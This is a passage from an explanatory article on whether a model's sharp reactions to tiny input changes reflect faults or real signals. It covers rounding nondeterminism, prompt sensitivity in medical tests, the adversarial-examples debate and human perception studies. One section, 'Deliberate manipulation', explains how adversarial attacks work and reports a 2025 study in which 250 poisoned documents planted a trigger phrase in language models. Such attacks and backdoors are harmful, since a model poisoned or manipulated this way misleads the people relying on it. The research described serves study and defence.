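Some of the pairs also differ in content. "My doctor says X will work" and "My doctor says X won't work" report opposite opinions, and a doctor's opinion is evidence. But the models had instructions to answer from the trial summaries, which were identical within each pair, so a reversed account of the trials is still a fault.

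### Rounding in computer arithmetic

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even without random sampling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a system that always picks the most probable next word may still write different text depending on whether it processes the prompt alone or with others.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *LLM-42* (2026) traces the problem in language models to batching, in which servers process several requests at once. Graphics chips order their additions differently depending on the number of requests, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a user's result.

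Rounding errors usually make no difference to the text. An error of 0.001 cannot change the order of the two leading candidates for the next word if their scores are 8.2 and 7.6, but it can if they are 8.2004 and 8.2001. The chosen word then becomes part of the input for the next one, so the rest of the text can diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. This is more likely in long answers. If rounding could flip one word in a thousand on average, a 1,000-word answer would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one such word.

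*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with the models always outputting the most probable next word. With a common 16-bit number format, accuracy and answer length varied between set-ups, and accuracy varied more for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

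*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) examines how such errors travel through a network. A language model turns the words of a prompt into vectors (long lists of numbers), passes them through many layers, and computes its word scores from the final vector. The researchers added small disturbances to the prompt's vectors and measured how far the final vector moved.

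They describe three regimes. In the stable regime, the disturbance is so small that rounding erases it, and the output stays identical to the last bit. In the chaotic regime, the disturbance survives, but rounding errors grow from layer to layer until they dominate the result. Disturbances of size 10<sup>−10</sup> grew by similar amounts in every direction, even those to which the network should barely respond. In the signal-dominated regime, the disturbance outweighs the rounding errors. Disturbances of size 0.1 moved the output furthest in the directions to which the network is most sensitive, as expected without rounding.

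When the researchers moved the input in extremely small steps, the output showed long plateaus and rare jumps. The median slope was zero because most steps changed nothing. The mean slope ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million, mainly because the steps were so small. The largest total movement of the final vector was about 0.015.

For ordinary prompts, the leading word was on average 0.5 to 1.0 points ahead of the runner-up, and the tiny disturbances hardly changed that lead. To study flips, Islam and colleagues adjusted the vectors of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two leading words had almost equal scores. They then tried a fine grid of disturbances no larger than 10<sup>−8</sup> along each axis. The leading word differed in 15–16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points, and the grid broke up into about 800 separate patches.

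This shows how rounding can flip a word, but not how often it does in practice. Nobody can type a change of 10<sup>−10</sup> into a prompt, and replacing even one letter changes the vectors by far more, which probably puts ordinary edits in the signal-dominated regime. The near-ties were artificial, and the results for one of the two models, GPT-OSS-20B, rest on ten prompts per dataset, compared with 100 for Llama-3.1-8B. Islam and colleagues also say that rounding explains failure rates of 23–31% in systems where several AI agents work together, but they did not test such a system.

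With more precise arithmetic, the three regimes still appeared, but at smaller disturbances. This is compatible with the 2025 experiments, where results were almost perfectly repeatable with 32-bit numbers, because smaller rounding errors can only flip a choice between options that are more closely tied, and such ties are rarer.

Coarser rounding can also make a model more sensitive to wording. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer digits. Alkaeed and colleagues ran their main medical tests with 4-bit weights and repeated them with 16-bit weights for eight of the models. In 12 of 16 comparisons, rewording changed the 4-bit version's answers more often. The researchers call the effect small, which is fair for most of the models, but for Llama 3.1 8B on one collection, the rate of changed answers rose from 3% with 16-bit weights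 to 7% with 4-bit weights.

### Irrelevant details and wording

Models also respond to features of the input that should not matter, probably because wording and content are correlated in their training text. For instance, doctors and patients use different words and tend to get different replies. A model that has learned such associations may change its answer when only the wording changes.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analyse the effect with the slopes introduced at the start. Let x and x′ be the vectors for two wordings of a prompt, and p the probability that the model gives to a particular next word. If the difference between the wordings is small, then approximately

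$$|\log p(x') - \log p(x)| \le \lVert \nabla \log p(x) \rVert \cdot \lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

The gradient ∇ lists the slope of log p with respect to every number in the input, and the double bars denote length. Two wordings with the same meaning can therefore get quite different scores if their vectors are far apart or the slopes are steep. The formula treats the model as a straight line between the two prompts, which becomes less accurate as they move apart, but the bound still correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question typically affected the scores more than the question itself.

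In tests by Alkaeed and colleagues, rephrasing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language disrupted models the most. Spelling out abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice generally disrupted them less. Medical training did not reliably make models steadier.

Qin, Wang and colleagues examined 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). They split each output score into contributions from single words and from combinations of words, then measured how much these shifted after a subtle edit. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models with further training on example answers, and when the prompt contained worked examples. It was also lower in dense models, which use all their weights for every word, than in models that use only some of them. All four factors mainly reduced shifts in the contributions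 that involve few words.

The strongest models appear much steadier, so the high rates of changed answers in small models are a poor guide to how the best current ones behave. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested systems that read medical images together with text, using four equivalent wordings based on different styles of clinical notes. In the harder of two settings, Gemini 3 Pro had an agreement score of 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947, which the study calls near-perfect. Even in the easier setting, the older open model LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.391 and Janus-Pro only 0.046.

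Consistent answers may also be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers to medical questions but had the lowest accuracy, between 33.0% and 43.5%.

Extra details are harder to judge than rewordings, because deciding whether a model should have ignored a detail requires medical judgment. Yun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues in which changes of tone, sentence structure and demographic details shifted treatment recommendations by 7–9% on average. A patient's sex does not affect the treatment of a broken finger but may matter a great deal for abdominal pain.

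### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can search for the change that affects the output most. The early cases involved spam filters. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that a learning program could defeat a filter by finding which words to add to a message. That year, Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that spammers could get past linear filters by inserting "good words". Each good word moves the score slightly towards "not spam", and enough of them outweigh the rest of the message.

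Battista Biggio and others showed in 2012 and 2013 that these attacks work on non-linear systems such as neural networks, which many researchers had hoped would resist them. From 2014, Christian Szegedy and others fooled deep image-recognition networks with small, computed changes to the picture.

The reason that small changes can have such a large effect is easiest to see in a linear score,

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b,$$

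where the x's are the input numbers, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. Suppose that an attacker may change each input number by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every number with a positive weight by ε and decreases every number with a negative weight by ε. No two contributions cancel, and the total change is

$$\Delta s = \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|).$$

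If a picture has a million pixels, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, and ε is a thousandth of the full brightness scale, then changing one pixel by ε moves the score by a millionth. Changing every pixel by ε moves the score by 1 if all the changes push it in the same direction. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.001. Random trials therefore reveal little about attacks, because a coordinated change of the same size per pixel has a thousand times the effect.

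The attack works when many small weights add up to a large total, which ordinary training does not prevent. A large number of inputs is not enough by itself. If the score were the average brightness, each weight would be one millionth, the weights would add up to 1, and no change within the limit could move the score by more than ε.

A deep network is not linear, but its score is almost linear over small enough changes to the input, and the gradient then acts as the weights. The attacker computes the gradient, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and usually repeats the process because the gradient changes as the image does. If the picture still shows the same thing, the changed answer is a fault. It may still come from a non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the answer in the data, and not just from a blind spot of one model.

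Attacks are harder outside the computer, where a slight rotation or change of light can undo a computed pattern, but they are still possible. Researchers printed a toy turtle whose texture made a Google image recognition system label it a rifle from any angle. The security company McAfee put a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign. A camera system formerly used in Tesla cars misread the sign, and the car drove 50 miles per hour over the limit.

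Defences were still partial in 2025 and 2026. For most news articles, Abad Rocamora and colleagues' text classifiers could not guarantee a correct answer after even a one-character edit. Reznik and Sipper studied image classifiers that had been made less sensitive to small changes and found that they still diverged from human judgement.

An attacker can also tamper with the training data so that a chosen phrase later sets off a sharp reaction. In 2025, researchers at the British AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. As few as 250 of these documents made models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers did not establish whether such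 a trigger would survive the further training that developers normally do before release.

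## Can a reaction be right when people see no reason for it?

A model can react correctly to a pattern that people can't see, as long as the pattern actually predicts the answer. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial examples work by altering such patterns. If so, some reactions that look like malfunctions come from patterns the model has learned correctly from its data.

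The best-known case for this view comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the data. A useful feature is also robust if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

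$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong one. Suppose that certain pixels are 0.01 brighter than average in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs. This faint texture predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 can give a cat the texture of a dog, though not reshape its ears. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor the ears over the texture.

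### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could teach a network the right answers. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the photographs.
2. They took each training photograph, say of a cat, and chose another class, say "deer". They then altered the photograph imperceptibly until the classifier answered "deer".
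3. They labelled the altered photograph "deer".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. They tested the new classifier on untouched photographs with their true labels.

In one version, they chose the new class at random for each photograph. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that every cat became a "deer", for instance, and every dog became a "frog". They also ran both versions on some larger photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine classes.

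| Training set | Accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on untouched ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% or 11%. The result is surprising because a person would see only mislabelled pictures in the new training set. When the labels are random, the visible animal is unrelated to the label. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible animals would call every real cat a deer and score zero. Only the imperceptible alteration reliably links an altered cat to the label "deer". Since the new network recognised real deer, the alteration must have contained something that real photographs of deer also contain.

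The fixed rule also addresses a technical concern. Altering an image towards "deer" might add a faint trace of a visible deer, and Gabriel Goh showed that a network can gain a little accuracy from such traces when the labels are random. Under the fixed rule, the trace would have to compete with a complete, clearly visible cat.

The old network determined every alteration, and *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on the experiment, led to a debate about whether the new network merely copies it. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be reproducing the old one's weights. It can take over the old network's features, but they argue that this would produce a useful classifier only if those features predicted something about real photographs.

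Their account also explains why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network fools others as well. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar non-robust features, so an attack on those features affects all of them. In support, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered photographs. The designs that learned the most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

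The altered image still shows a cat, so the network's switch to "deer" is over-sensitivity. In natural photographs, the faint pattern appears with the animal, so a network that reacts to the pattern will usually be right. The attacker changes the pattern without changing the animal. The experiment is therefore evidence that reacting to something people can't see can be justified, but not that the network's reaction to an adversarial example is correct.

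### Adversarial examples that contain no such pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples exploit nothing in the data. He trained one network to attack and ten others of the same design from different random starting weights. He then searched for small alterations that made the attacked network give a chosen wrong answer while the other ten kept the right one. In symbols, he looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

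$$L(f, x', t) + \text{average of } L(f_i, x', y),$$

where f is the attacked network, the f<sub>i</sub> are the other ten, t is the wrong class and y is the true one. The loss L is small when a network confidently gives the stated class. The second term penalises any alteration that the other networks also read as evidence for the wrong class.

He then repeated the training experiment, moving every label to the next class on the list. The table compares his alterations with those of a standard attack. Both could change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 of 255 levels.

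| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a freshly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered images: gives the true class of untouched photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered images: gives the next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last row measures how much the new network learned from the visible animals, since a network that did so would always answer with the next class. With Nakkiran's images, it learned from the visible animals and almost nothing else. His alterations fooled the attacked network nearly every time, but a new network learned nothing from them about real photographs. They are adversarial bugs because they exploit blind spots specific to one network's weights.

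The middle column also qualifies the original result. Even the standard attack produced a network whose predictions matched the visible animals more often than the hidden patterns. When Nakkiran limited the Euclidean size of the alteration instead, the predictions matched the hidden patterns more often, 33.2% to 27.3%. How strongly the hidden patterns influence a network therefore depends on the details of the attack.

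In another example, Nakkiran removed the hidden patterns. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can do this and withstand very large changes to the images. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. To memorise the wrong labels, its output had to change very sharply between nearly identical images, and these sharp changes have nothing to do with whether an image is black or white.

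Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result but replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that the result fits their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the alterations that fooled no other network.

Nakkiran's objection to their definition is harder to answer. He considers it empty because one can turn any robust feature into a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data, for example by adding a term that reacts only to images that never occur. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition allows odd constructions, such as a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. They argue that their experiment rules these out, because a network that learned only the useless part would not have recognised untouched photographs. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the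 definition.

### Are the hidden patterns useful beyond one way of training?

Ilyas and colleagues tested the patterns' usefulness only in supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks trained in other ways would learn the same patterns. They point out that a meaningless mark can predict a label if someone adds it to all the training pictures of one class, so a feature that helps with one task need not describe anything important about the pictures.

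The researchers made two versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version using supervised learning and three methods that use no labels during the main training. In these three methods, the network learns either to match differently edited copies of a picture, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's hidden states and measured its accuracy on ordinary test photographs. To make the methods comparable, they divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on the original photographs.

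With the least favourable of the four methods, the robust version scored 0.791 and the non-robust version 0.307. In the original supervised experiments, they scored almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.823. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same design that had learned in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than real features.

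The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The researchers had extracted the patterns from supervised networks, so it makes sense that supervised networks used them best. A method trained without labels may also miss a faint pattern that predicts the label well, because the pattern helps little in filling in a missing patch. In the original experiment, the patterns did predict the labels of untouched photographs, and Li and colleagues do not dispute that. Their results show that the patterns are much less useful to networks trained for other tasks, which is a reason to doubt that they are central to what makes an animal a deer.

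They also weakened the evidence from a companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. In that experiment, a network that learned from images containing mainly robust features seemed to withstand attacks without any special training, but most of this resistance disappeared under stronger attacks.

### Are they parts of things people can see?

A pattern that looks meaningless in isolation may still be part of a familiar object. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible objects, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A network can reasonably use this texture to identify a dog, but an attacker can imitate a patch of texture far more easily than a whole dog. The alternative is that the features respond to accidents of the dataset that have no connection with dogs.

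To distinguish the two possibilities, the researchers used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to train a network on adversarially altered and relabelled images, which was meant to teach it only non-robust features. They then tested it on images made to contain only robust features. The network should do better than chance on these images if the non-robust features were parts of visible objects, but not if they were accidental patterns separate from those objects.

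With random labels, the network scored about 21–23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24–31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. Labels that followed a fixed rule should push accuracy below chance if the features were unrelated, but the network scored 11–14% on CIFAR-10 and 22–24% on the ImageNet version.

The ImageNet results are fairly clear, but the margin on CIFAR-10 is thin under the stricter test. The method also depends on the test images containing only robust features. Later work, discussed below, found that images made this way still contain non-robust ones, which could account for some of the success. The idea is still plausible, and it would explain why a classifier can be accurate for good reasons and yet easy to fool. Springer and colleagues allow that features tied to accidents of the dataset may also exist, and the idea would not explain those.

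### Interference between features

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause inside the network. A layer of a network represents each input as a fixed number of values, one per dimension, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the resulting space. A 500-dimensional space has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that must let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

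When two directions overlap, activating one feature also slightly activates the other. If feature i has strength a<sub>i</sub> and direction v<sub>i</sub>, with every direction scaled to length 1, then the network reads feature j as

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is the interference from all the other features. Suppose 50 features each overlap with "deer" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "deer", although the evidence for a deer has not changed. Only a few features are active at once in ordinary pictures, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can produce combinations that never occur naturally.

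Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in an artificial task where they could calculate the right answer after any alteration. Each input contained numerical evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. A small network had to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, for example 30 classes into 10 dimensions. The researchers calculated which alteration would be most effective and compared it with those found by a standard attack. The similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

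The same researchers varied how much networks resembled each other in the way they arranged their features. As the arrangements became more alike, the share of adversarial examples that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%. The arrangement depends partly on which features occur together in the data, so networks trained on similar data tend to have similar weaknesses. Image classifiers with a narrow layer added before the output also showed the predicted structure.

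*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) took a related approach in small artificial networks. The researchers made features rarer in the data, which led the networks to pack more features into each dimension. The networks became more vulnerable to attack as the packing increased, except for a dip in vulnerability where features lay in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

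Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, so other causes remain possible. The artificial task matters for the wider dispute because almost all the attacks could transfer between networks even though the right answer provably stayed the same. An alteration may therefore fool many networks without being good evidence for the new answer. The networks may all be wrong because they compress similar data in similar ways.

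### The retrained-copies test

By 2026, most researchers in the dispute agreed that both hidden patterns and bugs exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to tell which of the two a given adversarial example exploits. It starts from the observation that networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, often end up with very similar decision boundaries. A pattern in the data should affect all of these networks, while a bug should affect only one.

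The test has four steps:

1. Train several copies of the attacked network with the same data and procedure but different random starting weights. Crawford and colleagues used four.
2. Give the copies the original image and average the probabilities they assign to each class. Do the same for the altered image.
3. Measure how far apart the two averages are. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and largest when they have no class in common.
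4. Divide the result by the average distance between real images of the two classes involved.

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{distance between the averages for the original and altered image}}{\text{usual distance between real images of the two classes}}$$

The last step is necessary because some networks are more confident than others. Suppose the usual distance between real cats and real deer is 0.8. If altering a cat to fool the attacked network moves the copies' average by 0.72, the score is 0.9, which means the average moved almost as far as it would between a real cat and a real deer. If the average moves by 0.04, the score is 0.05, and the alteration probably exploits a bug in the attacked network.

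Crawford and colleagues applied the test to successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier. The right-hand columns give the share of those attacks with very low scores.

| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 levels | Images still classified correctly | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
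| 8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

When the attacker could make only tiny changes, most of the successful attacks exploited bugs. With larger changes, nearly all of the successful attacks altered something the copies also reacted to. On photographs of house numbers, the share below 0.10 also fell, from 34.7% at 3 levels to 1.2% at 16 levels.

Bugs still exist at 8 levels. Nakkiran's attack found them 98.6% of the time under that limit because he searched for them. The table shows what a standard attack tends to find. Such attacks follow the model's slopes, and predictive patterns in the training data largely shape those slopes.

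To check the test further, Crawford and colleagues repeated the training experiment with fixed new labels and got 33.4% accuracy on untouched photographs. With alterations designed by Nakkiran's method not to fool any other network, accuracy fell to 7.8%, which is below chance. A low score therefore goes with alterations from which a new network learns nothing.

The other check used image augmentation, which makes small random edits to pictures, such as flipping, cropping, slightly rotating or recolouring them. The classifier had learned during training to give the same answer despite such edits. The researchers applied the edits to adversarial images with changes of up to 16 levels. Among images from a standard attack, 95.1% kept the wrong label and 4.5% returned to the original one. Among images built to fool only the attacked network, 3.9% kept the wrong label and 85.7% returned to the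 original.

This is a large difference, and editing a picture takes much less computation than retraining a network. But the researchers deliberately made the low-transfer images as extreme as possible, and attacks in practice may fall between the two groups. Crawford and colleagues describe bugs and pattern-based attacks as two ends of a continuum. They add that the augmentation check depends on which edits the network saw in training and how strong those edits were.

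The test also helped explain how different kinds of training protect a network. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights do little harm. At 1 level per pixel, it cut the share of attacks with scores below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average change needed to alter the hidden patterns was 0.013 of the brightness scale with or without this method, compared with 0.051 for a network trained on adversarial examples. The method therefore removes many blind spots but leaves the network just as reliant on faint patterns.

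Crawford and colleagues also re-examined networks trained on images meant to contain only robust features. At 8 levels, most successful attacks on such a network altered patterns that its copies shared, and few exploited bugs. The researchers conclude that non-robust features had survived in the images, which complicates Springer and colleagues' experiment, as mentioned above.

### What agreement among copies can establish

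A low score is fairly good evidence of a fault, but not proof. If four networks with the same training don't react to a change and a fifth does, the fifth has probably reacted because of a quirk in its own weights. However, it may by chance have learned a real but difficult pattern that the others missed. Crawford and colleagues warn that the test may fail where results vary a lot between training runs, and rare patterns are a likely source of such variation.

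A high score shows only that the copies share a reaction, and they also share nearly everything else, including their design, training procedure and data. Their agreement could come from a pattern that really indicates the answer, from the shared interference that Stevinson and colleagues produced, or from an artefact, which is a pattern created by the way people collected or processed the data.

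In an invented example, two hospitals supply equal numbers of chest X-rays to train a model that detects pneumonia. At hospital A, 40% of the patients have pneumonia, and the scanner leaves a grid on the images that is too faint to see. At hospital B, 10% have pneumonia and there is no grid. The grid predicts pneumonia well in these data, so every retrained copy of the model is likely to learn to use it. Adding the grid to an X-ray from hospital B would raise the predicted risk in all the copies and could produce a high score. If hospital B later buys the same scanner as hospital A, the model will flag far more of hospital B's patients, although they are no sicker.

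Testing the model on X-rays that were not used in training would not reveal the problem if they came from the same two hospitals. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has the same limit. Their untouched test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so high accuracy on them shows that the hidden patterns predict the right class within those collections, but not that they would do so in photographs that someone else had gathered in another way.

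The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a more general version of this argument in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He objects that the debate treats every pattern as either signal or noise. Artefacts can predict new cases, which noise cannot, so researchers may mistake them for signal. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, indicates where the light source is and how bright it is, although the lens produces the flare's shape and nothing in the scene looks like it.

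One of his examples is the overshoot that appears when engineers approximate a signal that jumps by adding up smooth waves, as they often do. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The overshoot is very useful for locating the jump but misleading about the signal's height there, so whether it counts as an error depends on which of the two someone wants to know. Similarly, the grid on the X-rays is useful for identifying which scanner took them but not for deciding whom to treat.

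Buckner allows that a pattern can be real even if people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Anyone studying how these birds choose mates would need to know about those contrasts. He speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may likewise rely on complex patterns, spread along the whole molecule, that people cannot grasp. If so, the same kind of sensitivity that makes an image classifier easy to fool would make these networks more accurate than human-designed alternatives.

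Buckner proposes finding out how different artefacts arise, so that researchers can tell them from real hidden patterns. This has worked before. Early image-generating networks produced images with faint checkerboards. Researchers traced these to the way the networks enlarged images and then largely eliminated them.

He also recommends triangulation, which means studying the same question with several very different methods and trusting the answers they agree on. Retrained copies are a weak form of triangulation because only their random starting weights differ. Li and colleagues' comparison of four training methods is a stronger form, and the non-robust features did badly in it. But varying the method can only expose artefacts that come from the method. Every method might find the scanner's grid, because the grid is in the images. To expose it, researchers would need X-rays from hospitals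 where the scanner and the rate of pneumonia are not linked in the same way.

Finally, Buckner proposes testing a pattern by intervening on it. If changing the pattern changes the thing it is supposed to indicate, the pattern is probably not an artefact. For example, if chemists used a hidden pattern that a network had found in proteins to try to produce a particular fold, and the protein folded that way, this would be strong evidence that the pattern is real. By contrast, adding a grid to an X-ray does not change whether the patient has pneumonia.

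Applying this test too strictly can rule out good evidence. Covering a measles rash with make-up does not cure measles, but the rash is a reliable sign of the disease because the disease causes it. To test a sign like this, one has to intervene on the disease. The rash fades as the patient recovers, whereas the grid stays on the X-ray until someone replaces the scanner. Buckner allows for such cases and says that some sciences may have to settle for showing that a pattern holds across many situations.

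## Why do people struggle to tell a fault from a signal?

Someone who sees a system react sharply rarely has retrained copies of the model or data from another hospital to check the reaction against. Without these, the reaction is hard to judge because people notice different patterns from those the model uses, real changes are rare, people's trust in a system changes with experience, and they often learn the truth late or never.

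### People and models notice different patterns

An obvious way to judge a surprising answer is to look at the input and ask whether the answer makes sense. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested how well people can anticipate a classifier's answers by showing about 1,800 people, across eight online experiments, images that other researchers had designed to fool it. In seven of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had named the object in each picture, sometimes with surprising results, and asked them to guess its answer.

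The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled a bagel. Participants chose between the network's label for a pattern and a random label from one of the other patterns. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify images, including images the machines get wrong.

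Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. They calculated the average agreement in every experiment:

| Images | Participants chose between | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
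| Abstract patterns | all 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | eight images for one label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | nine digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | network's label and a random one | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture | network's label and a random one | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance, because attention and motivation affect raw scores. With 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance. But matching the network on two of the 48 images was enough, and half of those who matched it on exactly one image were also counted. Dujmović and colleagues point out that 45% of participants would have passed this test blindfolded. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half of the images.

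In their own first experiment, Dujmović and colleagues showed participants ten of the abstract patterns, each with four labels. Participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three other labels came at random from the original list, but only 28.5% of the time when the researchers picked others that also suited the picture. That is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. One pattern, for example, contained a glowing orange curve. The network called it a volcano, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp can also have such a curve. The network could have chosen any of these labels, and it was more than 99% confident in its answers.

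The researchers chose the rival labels to be difficult, so 28.5% is no more typical than 74%. Both results would make sense if people use a colour or a curve to rule out some labels and then guess among the rest. Being able to see why a classifier chose a label is therefore also a poor test of whether the label is right. Most people could see some resemblance to a bagel in the golden blob once they were shown the label, but it was not a bagel. Zhou and Firestone add that people can distinguish something that looks like a dog, as a cloud may, from something that appears to be a dog. The classifiers in these experiments had to choose a label, so they could not make that distinction.

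Most of these images had visible alterations, but attackers often exploit non-robust features through tiny changes spread across every pixel. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher such changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that even these affect people slightly, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of nearly identical pictures and could look for as long as they liked. For example, both pictures might show the same omelette, one altered to make networks favour "cat" and the other "truck", and participants chose which looked more like a cat. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels, they chose the picture altered towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time. A network not used to make the alterations did so 85.3% of the time. The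 effect on people was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger alterations.

In other rounds, participants saw the same pairs and had to say which picture looked more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, which suggests that they weren't simply picking the more distorted picture. A second experiment compared each alteration with its mirror image, and a third asked which of two cat pictures looked more like a cat. Each design has a weakness (participants in the third, for instance, may only have been responding to sharpening or blurring), but in all of them, people's choices were biased in the direction the networks predicted.

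The researchers also flashed pictures altered by up to 32 levels at 38 people. The alterations increased errors, but this is weaker evidence because large alterations can hide parts of the picture. In a version with no time limit, people still confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the same alteration was upside down.

Participants rarely misclassified a single altered picture when they had time to study it, even at 16 levels. Their visual system apparently registers some of the pattern the network responds to, but the visible object outweighs it. A person who sees no reason for the model's answer has therefore learned little about whether the input contains a predictive pattern.

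### Real changes are rare

Even a system that detects real changes well can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it examines 10,000 readings, and 10 of them contain a real change. If it reacts to 9 of those 10 and to 1% of the others, it produces about 100 false alarms.

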